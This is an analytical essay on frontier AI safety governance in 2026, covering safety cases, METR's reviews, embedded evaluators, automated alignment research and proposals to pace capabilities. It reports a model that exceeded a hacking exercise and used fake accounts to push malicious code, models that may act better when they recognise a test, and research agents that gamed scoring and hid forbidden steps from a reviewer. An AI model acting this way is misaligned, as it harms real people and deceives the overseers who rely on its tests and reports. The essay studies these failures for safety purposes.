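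Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI now makes such judgements. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

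According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. This may put the analysis closer to the people who can act on it. It may also make it harder for anyone to object to a release as a whole, especially if the staff who assess a model work in the teams trying to ship it. The August slowdown shows that OpenAI could still hold a model back after the change.

### Safety cases and tests that models can recognise

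A threshold marks when a model needs more protection. To show that the protection is enough, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's 186-page August document, cited here as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), works much like a safety case.

Anthropic concludes that the risk from misalignment is "low", up from "very low" in February. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm. It considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. If such a model did exist, Anthropic thinks the company's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The "low" rating therefore depends heavily on the claim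 that no such model exists.

Anthropic bases this belief on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, the training of the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. The company thinks each of these four reasons, on its own, makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a very strong case, but only if they wouldn't all fail at once. If models can recognise tests and behave better in them, the evidence from earlier models and from current ones could be wrong for the same reason.

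Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. A sound model passes the tests 95% of the time, and a flawed one passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of a flaw to about 2%. But if a flawed model recognises the tests and also passes 95% of the time, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests of this kind the developer runs. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

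This problem has already affected how experts interpret a real incident. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, a safety case could look stronger with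 each new model even though the models were no safer.

### Predicting loss of control from behaviour

A more ambitious use of tests would be to combine many small warning signs into a forecast. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried this in November with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers. They measured misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring. They divided these into 13 narrower aspects, including self-preservation, hacking skill and deception, and used 29 sets of tasks to score them. The overall score is a product:

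loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the scores reflects the idea that a model needs all three to be dangerous. For example, invented scores of 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.4 for evasion give 0.16. If better monitoring cut evasion to 0.1, the result would fall to 0.04, with motive and capability unchanged.

To test whether the score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios, such as one in which several AI systems work together to get around a restriction, with 20 variations of each. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful objective and a monitor running the older GPT-4.1 model didn't catch it. Across the 13 models, the score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), so the score accounts for about 70% of the differences between models' average failure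 rates (0.84² ≈ 0.71). The correlation was only 0.57 for individual models in particular scenarios, so the score is much less useful for predicting which scenarios a model will fail in.

Thirteen models is a small sample. By the usual formula, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. That range assumes the models are independent, but five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers also built each scenario by combining aspects that the score already measures, which makes some correlation likely. The models include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are about a year old.

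The score can therefore help a developer rank models and decide what to fix. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to monitoring evasion. The score doesn't give the probability that people will lose control of a real system. A model that concealed its motives well during the tests could get a reassuringly low score.

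### Why METR thought the risk was low

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's argument supports its conclusion. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They considered whether Anthropic was right that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

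Their best guess was that it was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

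This conclusion is reassuring about the models of July, but it gives little support to the idea that safety is keeping ahead of capabilities. A safety case that relies on what a model can't do gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's first two risk reports came out about six months apart. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, then after six months they can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8). The developer has to replace that argument with good evidence about alignment or safeguards before models gain the abilities they now lack, and METR did not find such evidence in the report.

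The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

METR had much more access in November, when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had clarified in April that its threshold for AI research is met when AI doubles the rate of progress in overall capabilities, not when it doubles researchers' productivity. METR's estimate of the speed-up is too uncertain to show whether AI has doubled that rate.

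Anthropic had a similar problem in February, when it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like. It chose to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly more capable model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain tests if the report's standard of proof is high enough, and outside review can help keep it high. In May, METR judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

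### Evaluators inside the companies

Reviewers who only read a company's report depend on the company to choose the evidence. Amodei's wider plan for pacing AI begins with embedded evaluators, who would be outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

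METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 in September illustrates the older arrangement. METR had ten business days to test the model's capabilities, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold or whether the model was aligned (METR, 2026). In February and March, METR had also run a broader pilot on the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

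In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, writes that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can remove confidential information, as it did in the November assessment, but METR has the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

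Preparing for outside review can itself uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. While assembling records to share with METR in August, it found a fourth incident in a set of tests with internet access that the search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Separately, METR reports that an outside test in October found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

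The comparison with banking has serious problems. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

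The charge about independence seems too strong for METR's work so far, since METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence quite bluntly. The charge about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor has legal powers and answers to the state. METR can publish an alarming finding, but it can't stop a training run, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

Wider access also creates a security risk, because evaluators hold information that thieves would want. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

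### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

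The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs to protect secrets, including details that could help someone steal a model or evade its monitors. But the dismissals could weaken outside review even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what the employee left out.

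On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The protocols cover the right subjects, but their success will depend on whether staff trust them after October.

### What the laws add

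Governments have started to turn parts of these voluntary arrangements into legal duties. GovAI notes that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares the American state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) sets out the EU's powers.

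| Law | Start | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
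| European Union, AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws make it harder for a company to abandon its framework or keep a serious incident quiet, but developers still largely decide where to set their thresholds and what counts as enough protection. The legally required audits in Illinois address one of Gyges's objections, since a developer can't simply cancel them. California's whistleblower protection could matter in disputes like the one at OpenAI, though how far it would apply depends on facts the two sides contest.

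European law has more influence on what the frameworks contain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four risks that the EU's Code of Practice singles out: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, is included in this document, which seems to exist largely to satisfy regulators.

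The European penalties are also much larger. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, enough to affect a decision about whether to delay a model. The power to restrict market access is stronger still, because it lets someone other than the developer hold a model back. But that power applies most clearly to models on sale. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the testing in which agents hacked other companies.

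## Using AI to do alignment research

Laws and safety frameworks can hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. A developer could also try to get the safeguards ready sooner by having AI do much of the alignment research. If AI sped up safety work as much as capability work, developers would have less need to slow capability work down. OpenAI publicly committed substantial resources to this idea in 2023, and it is still central to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans.

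### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to tell good output from bad, but the company expected people to become unreliable judges of systems much smarter than themselves.

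The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it "to solve the rest of the problem", according to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The automated researcher would have to be aligned first. To do this, the team wanted AI systems to help people judge difficult work and to search models for bad behaviour and suspicious internal processes. It also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

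OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said the team never learned whether this meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The promised amount was also fixed. If a company's computing power doubles every year, it has 16 times as much after four years, and 20% of the original amount is then 1.25% of the total.

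The team never got close to 20%, according to about six people who spoke to Kahn, and OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model.

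The team didn't have the chips to try its more ambitious ideas, so this history is weak evidence about whether the plan could have worked. It is better evidence that a company can easily underfund a safety commitment when nobody has agreed how to measure it.

### The current plans

Pachocki says OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. OpenAI thinks it could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it more, but considers automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement more urgent. Pachocki wants the automated researchers to produce new alignment methods and to help build a safety case for each more capable model. He doesn't expect this to be enough on its own, and favours combining it with a coordinated slowdown where needed.

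Anthropic wants to automate alignment research for a similar reason, "to let safety research keep pace" as AI begins to build itself. Leike has worked on this at Anthropic since leaving OpenAI. But in its June report, quoted by The Decoder, the company wrote that whether alignment can be solved under full recursive self-improvement is "something we are least certain about".

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the loop common to such plans. Many copies of the current model, Agent N, work with people on alignment methods for its successor, Agent N+1. The AI proposes a method, writes the code and runs the experiments. People or other AI systems check the results. If a method passes, the developer uses it on Agent N+1. The loop also has to produce an estimate of how likely it is that Agent N+1 isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate).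 Agent N+1 then does a larger share of the work in the next round.

The first agent must not be scheming, because the alignment of every later agent depends on it. The hope is that each agent can then do the research needed to align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Mistakes could still accumulate. If each round had a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, the chance of ten good rounds in a row would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. A failed round would also make later rounds less reliable, because a misaligned agent would be helping to assess its successor.

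At OpenAI, people still do the parts of this loop that require the most judgement. According to an OpenAI post that Fortune quotes, they set research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Two experiments at Anthropic

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The weak "teacher" had half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the strong "student" had four billion. Both had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

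gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the agents, because they worked 800 hours in total and could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times.

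Some agents also gamed the scoring by changing their answer to a single question, resubmitting, and working out the correct answer from whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching them led to new ones. The agents' best method did carry over to new mathematics and coding problems, so the gain didn't come only from tricks. But when the team tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no improvement beyond noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly.

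In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made the test broader and harder to game. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train each of ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, out of a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not see the test questions, copy behaviour from a stronger model, or significantly damage the small model's general abilities.

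Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of their improvements on them. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0)^(1/3) = 0. An agent therefore can't make up for a complete failure on one benchmark by doing well on the others.

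The agents improved on all ten problems. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in tests with Petri, an automated auditing tool from 2025 that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking about six hours on average to do so. However, the people couldn't run experiments and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what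 the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 devised further training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version's alignment scores on the ten problems were close to the released model's. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the full loop, because an AI system did alignment work on a model of commercial size. But good scores on ten known problems don't establish that a model is aligned in general.

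### Results that nobody can score

In both experiments, the agents had a numerical score to raise. Much capability work can be measured in a similar way, because a developer can see whether a model solves more problems or whether its code runs faster. Important parts of safety work can't be, because a developer could directly test whether a powerful model would seize control only by giving it the chance. Safer tests are indirect, so a safety method can pass them and still fail to stop a model from seizing control when it has a real opportunity.

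So AI may speed up capability work more than safety work. Imagine that AI makes every task with a clear score ten times faster and is no help with the rest. If 80% of capability work has such a score but only 40% of safety work does, Amdahl's law makes capability work 3.6 times as fast and safety work 1.6 times. Two projects that each used to take a year would take 3.4 months and 7.7 months. Safety research would be moving faster than ever and would still finish four months late. (These percentages are made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

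As a partial answer, Wen and colleagues suggest that handing well-defined problems to agents gives people more time for vaguer ones that need their judgement. They also think the bottleneck will move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on without gaming them. If people can turn a vague safety problem into a good test, agents can do much of the remaining work.

This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the quality of the tests. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. AI also still needs help designing tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that starting agents from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results. The two findings are compatible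 if people currently contribute more by deciding what to measure than by suggesting how to raise the score.

### Trusting an untrustworthy researcher

A misaligned agent might sabotage an alignment method, or recommend one that makes its successor loyal to the agent's own goals. Even an agent that isn't scheming can mislead people if it has learned to chase high scores, because it will produce research that looks successful whether or not it is.

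One reply is to have AI systems check each other. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it could run. A further check compared the code with a short paper the agent had to write before seeing any results, so that the agent couldn't change its account afterwards. These checks and later monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents had hidden a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to get past the reviewer.

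The checks caught this, which is encouraging, but the 2.4% leaves out any cheating they missed. The reviewer was also the same model as the researcher, so a hidden flaw in one would probably be in the other. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current research agents weren't good enough at pinpointing reward hacks, which is what a reviewer has to do.

Developers could instead use a weaker model, which they have more reason to trust, to check a more capable one. The weaker model is less able to deceive them cleverly, but it is also more likely to miss deception by the stronger model. The weak-to-strong problem is therefore very important to this plan, and the loop needs small steps between generations.

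They could also restrict agents to work that people can verify. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than inventing those ideas would have. They expect this advantage to shrink if training rewards only results, since agents may eventually find methods that work for reasons nobody can follow. They suggest training agents to keep their research understandable, though this might slow it down.

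These replies work best on well-defined problems, where a dishonest researcher could do the least damage anyway. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Joe Carlsmith Audio*, describes the prospects for safely automating alignment research as "a real shot" with "a ton of ways to fail". That seems fair, since the experiments show that AI can do useful alignment research now, but not that people could rely on it for the problems they can't check.

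### When safety work improves capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the best-known example of safety research that also made AI more useful. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training rewards the main model for answers that the second model rates highly. This helps the main model avoid harmful answers and teaches it to follow instructions, and Pachocki says the method was key to training the early AI assistants. Advances in capabilities have also helped safety research, since chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only after developers built models that reason in writing. Pachocki describes progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined" with general progress in AI.

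The same problem is worse for automated alignment research. An agent that can try 150 training methods to reduce deception can presumably try 150 to improve coding. So a company that builds such an agent for safety research has also built much of what it needs to speed up capabilities research, and competition gives it a reason to use the agent for both.

The overlap also makes safety spending hard to measure. A company could label all its work on human feedback as safety or as product development, and report very different totals for the same work. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, but the estimate covers one week in 2026 and relies on staff's best-effort labels. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead and finds a clear downward trend in Anthropic's safety share, but it acknowledges that the share of research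 may not have changed if the teams working on capabilities have begun to publish more.

### Where the computing power should come from

More automated safety research requires chips that would otherwise be used for something else. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and another for outside customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to ask whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

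In the model, a company at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and doesn't present them as estimates.

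Safety research has diminishing returns in the model. If s is the share of computing power that goes to safety, knowledge accumulates at this speed compared with full-speed development:

½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

Half of the learning about safety, such as what a company learns by studying models already in use, needs no dedicated computing power. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, safety's share of computing power can rise from 5% to 14.8% without slowing capabilities. Safety knowledge then accumulates only about 36% faster, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

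Using the chips early lowers the chance of catastrophe further, to 51%. In the best version Gan found, safety work starts with more than a third of all computing power, and its share then shrinks. This helps because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger, and customers lose less when there are fewer chips and the models are weaker. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

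Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free once capability research ends. Whether chips for extra safety work should come from capability research or from serving customers therefore depends on how much of that freed computing power customers could use. If customers could use more than about 63.5% of the company's total computing power, the chips should come only from serving customers. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

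The answer also depends on how a company divides its computing power now. When capability research has a very large share, taking a little away slows it less. Gan finds that when the share is above about 64%, doing so should be worthwhile no matter how much computing power customers could use. Gan collects the following figures, most of which measure spending rather than chips.

| Company and period | Share of computing |
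|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% for research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% for research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% for research and development; at most 38% for paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% for paying customers |
| Anthropic, one week in 2026 | Safety had about 6% of research computing |

Anthropic therefore spent at least 73% of its 2026 computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company should make room for extra safety work by slowing capability research. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research. The share spent on capability research could be below 64%.

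The conclusion also depends on how quickly the value of extra computing power to customers diminishes. Under different assumptions, the 63.5% threshold can fall to 37% or rise far above 100%, in which case capability research should always contribute. Gan's case for slowing capabilities is stronger when most safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. Automating alignment research could weaken that case, since it would presumably make safety learning depend more on chips.

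Enforcing such a split would require knowing which work counts as safety. In Gan's model, a regulator gains more from learning whether safety research also advances capabilities than from learning whether it is unusually unproductive. Companies don't yet keep the records needed to enforce a split. Anthropic told investors that it manages its computing power as a single pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". If Anthropic made a promise like the one OpenAI made to Superalignment, an outside auditor would have trouble telling whether Anthropic had kept it.

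## Proposals to slow capability gains

An auditor who can't tell how much of a company's computing power goes to safety would also struggle to tell whether it had slowed down. A workable rule has to restrict something observable, such as how a company uses its chips, which models its researchers work with, or what a finished model can do. Several people and organisations proposed such rules between August and November 2026. None had become law by early December, though OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their own work.

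### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors whom Anthropic has since let in. They wouldn't slow capability gains themselves, but Amodei puts them first because someone inside a company must be able to check any later promise to slow down.

In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei warns that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. In the last step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Companies and governments could take the steps out of order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

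He wants developers to use the extra time to study current models, which he calls a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. The public would also have longer to decide how society should use the technology. The extra year or two he hopes for is a useful standard for judging more specific proposals.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Amodei's next essay partly meets this objection, because he asks for a government agency that could overrule the companies, including his own.

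### Five principles for a law

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the principles in more detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
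2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. Embedded evaluators would check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
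5. An agency would block the training or use of models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The power to stop a training run is the largest change from the rules Amodei proposed in June, which mostly concerned the release of finished models. Parekh writes that this power comes close to requiring a licence to train, since the agency could act even when no danger was imminent. That would bring the law close to the strict form of "safety first". The agency would also have to rely on forecasts about a model that didn't exist yet. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined procedure so that its decisions aren't arbitrary or secret.

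In September he had suggested limiting progress by either capping the computing power that companies use for capability research or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. The company can proceed as soon as its safeguards are good enough, whereas improving them wouldn't let it go any faster under a computing cap. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what "good enough" means, and a rule can easily leave that undefined, as OpenAI's own framework does.

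Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want companies that comply to escape liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

### The waiting period

AI companies have long used models for routine parts of their research, but Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let one build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He proposes a waiting period to separate the two. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reprints a passage in which the wait would initially be 60 to 90 days and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

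A 60-day wait doesn't delay research by 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If the old model makes research v_old times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it v_new times as fast, then a wait of w days costs

delay = w × (1 − v_old / v_new)

In a hypothetical example, a company whose old model made research 1.6 times as fast and whose new model makes it twice as fast would lose 12 days from a 60-day wait. If the new model made research eight times as fast, the company would lose 48 days. The rule therefore has little effect while models improve gradually and much more if capabilities suddenly jump, which is when people would most want it.

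The delays add up over successive models, but not to much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the rule into the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI might improve. In that model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Häggström, a mathematician, gets 84 days for the 14-day version by assuming that six more generations of models remain and that all progress stops during each wait, which he considers generous. All three figures are far below the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, although an agency could lengthen the wait and the other principles might add to the delay.

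Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei would presumably reply that slowing down alone would only give the lead to someone less careful.

The wait also gives a company time to test a model before that model can influence the design of its successor, a benefit these calculations leave out. Fourteen days is short for this, though longer than METR had to test Claude Opus 5.5. The exemption for safety work leaves a gap, because a misaligned model could do a lot of harm by sabotaging the monitors or alignment methods meant for the next model.

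To enforce the rule, an inspector would have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which tasks count as capability research. A company could try to evade the rule by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count as significant, or by describing research that advances both safety and capabilities as safety work.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published its proposals in August after about a week of work prompted by the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It assumes the US government would enforce them, and suggests starting with rules that need little preparation, then moving to better but harder ones.

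The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only internally. The government could require companies to use all their chips to serve outside customers, so they would keep earning money but couldn't train new frontier models. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could still stockpile data for later training and find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

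A longer-lasting option is to set minimum shares of computing power for certain uses. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. This would be a drastic change. By the figures Gan collected, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, so a 70% minimum would require the company to multiply that share by at least two and a half.

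The proposal requires publication because nobody can cleanly separate safety research from capability research. If a company used its safety chips to improve capabilities, it would use up its own computing power and then have to share the results with its competitors. The group would start at around 5% of computing power, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the arrangement seemed to work. But too much openness could make the research less useful, because a company won't run safety experiments on its best production code if it then has to publish that code. The group would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals how a model is built, and let auditors approve others. The proposal assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would.

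Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could limit which models companies use for AI research. The group's best guess is that these models should have finished training at least nine months earlier, which is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's waiting period. If the length of task that frontier models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow by about 8% in 14 days, by about 40% in 60 days, and nearly fivefold in nine months (2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8). Under a nine-month limit, a company's researchers would therefore have to work with much weaker assistants than the ones it was selling.

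A fixed minimum share of computing power would slow progress mostly early on, while models are still relatively weak, whereas the nine-month lag would allow faster progress at first and slow it more later. The group thinks extra time is more useful later because the dangers are greater and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. The lag would also let the public use a model before its developer can use it to build the next one, which would give society more time to respond.

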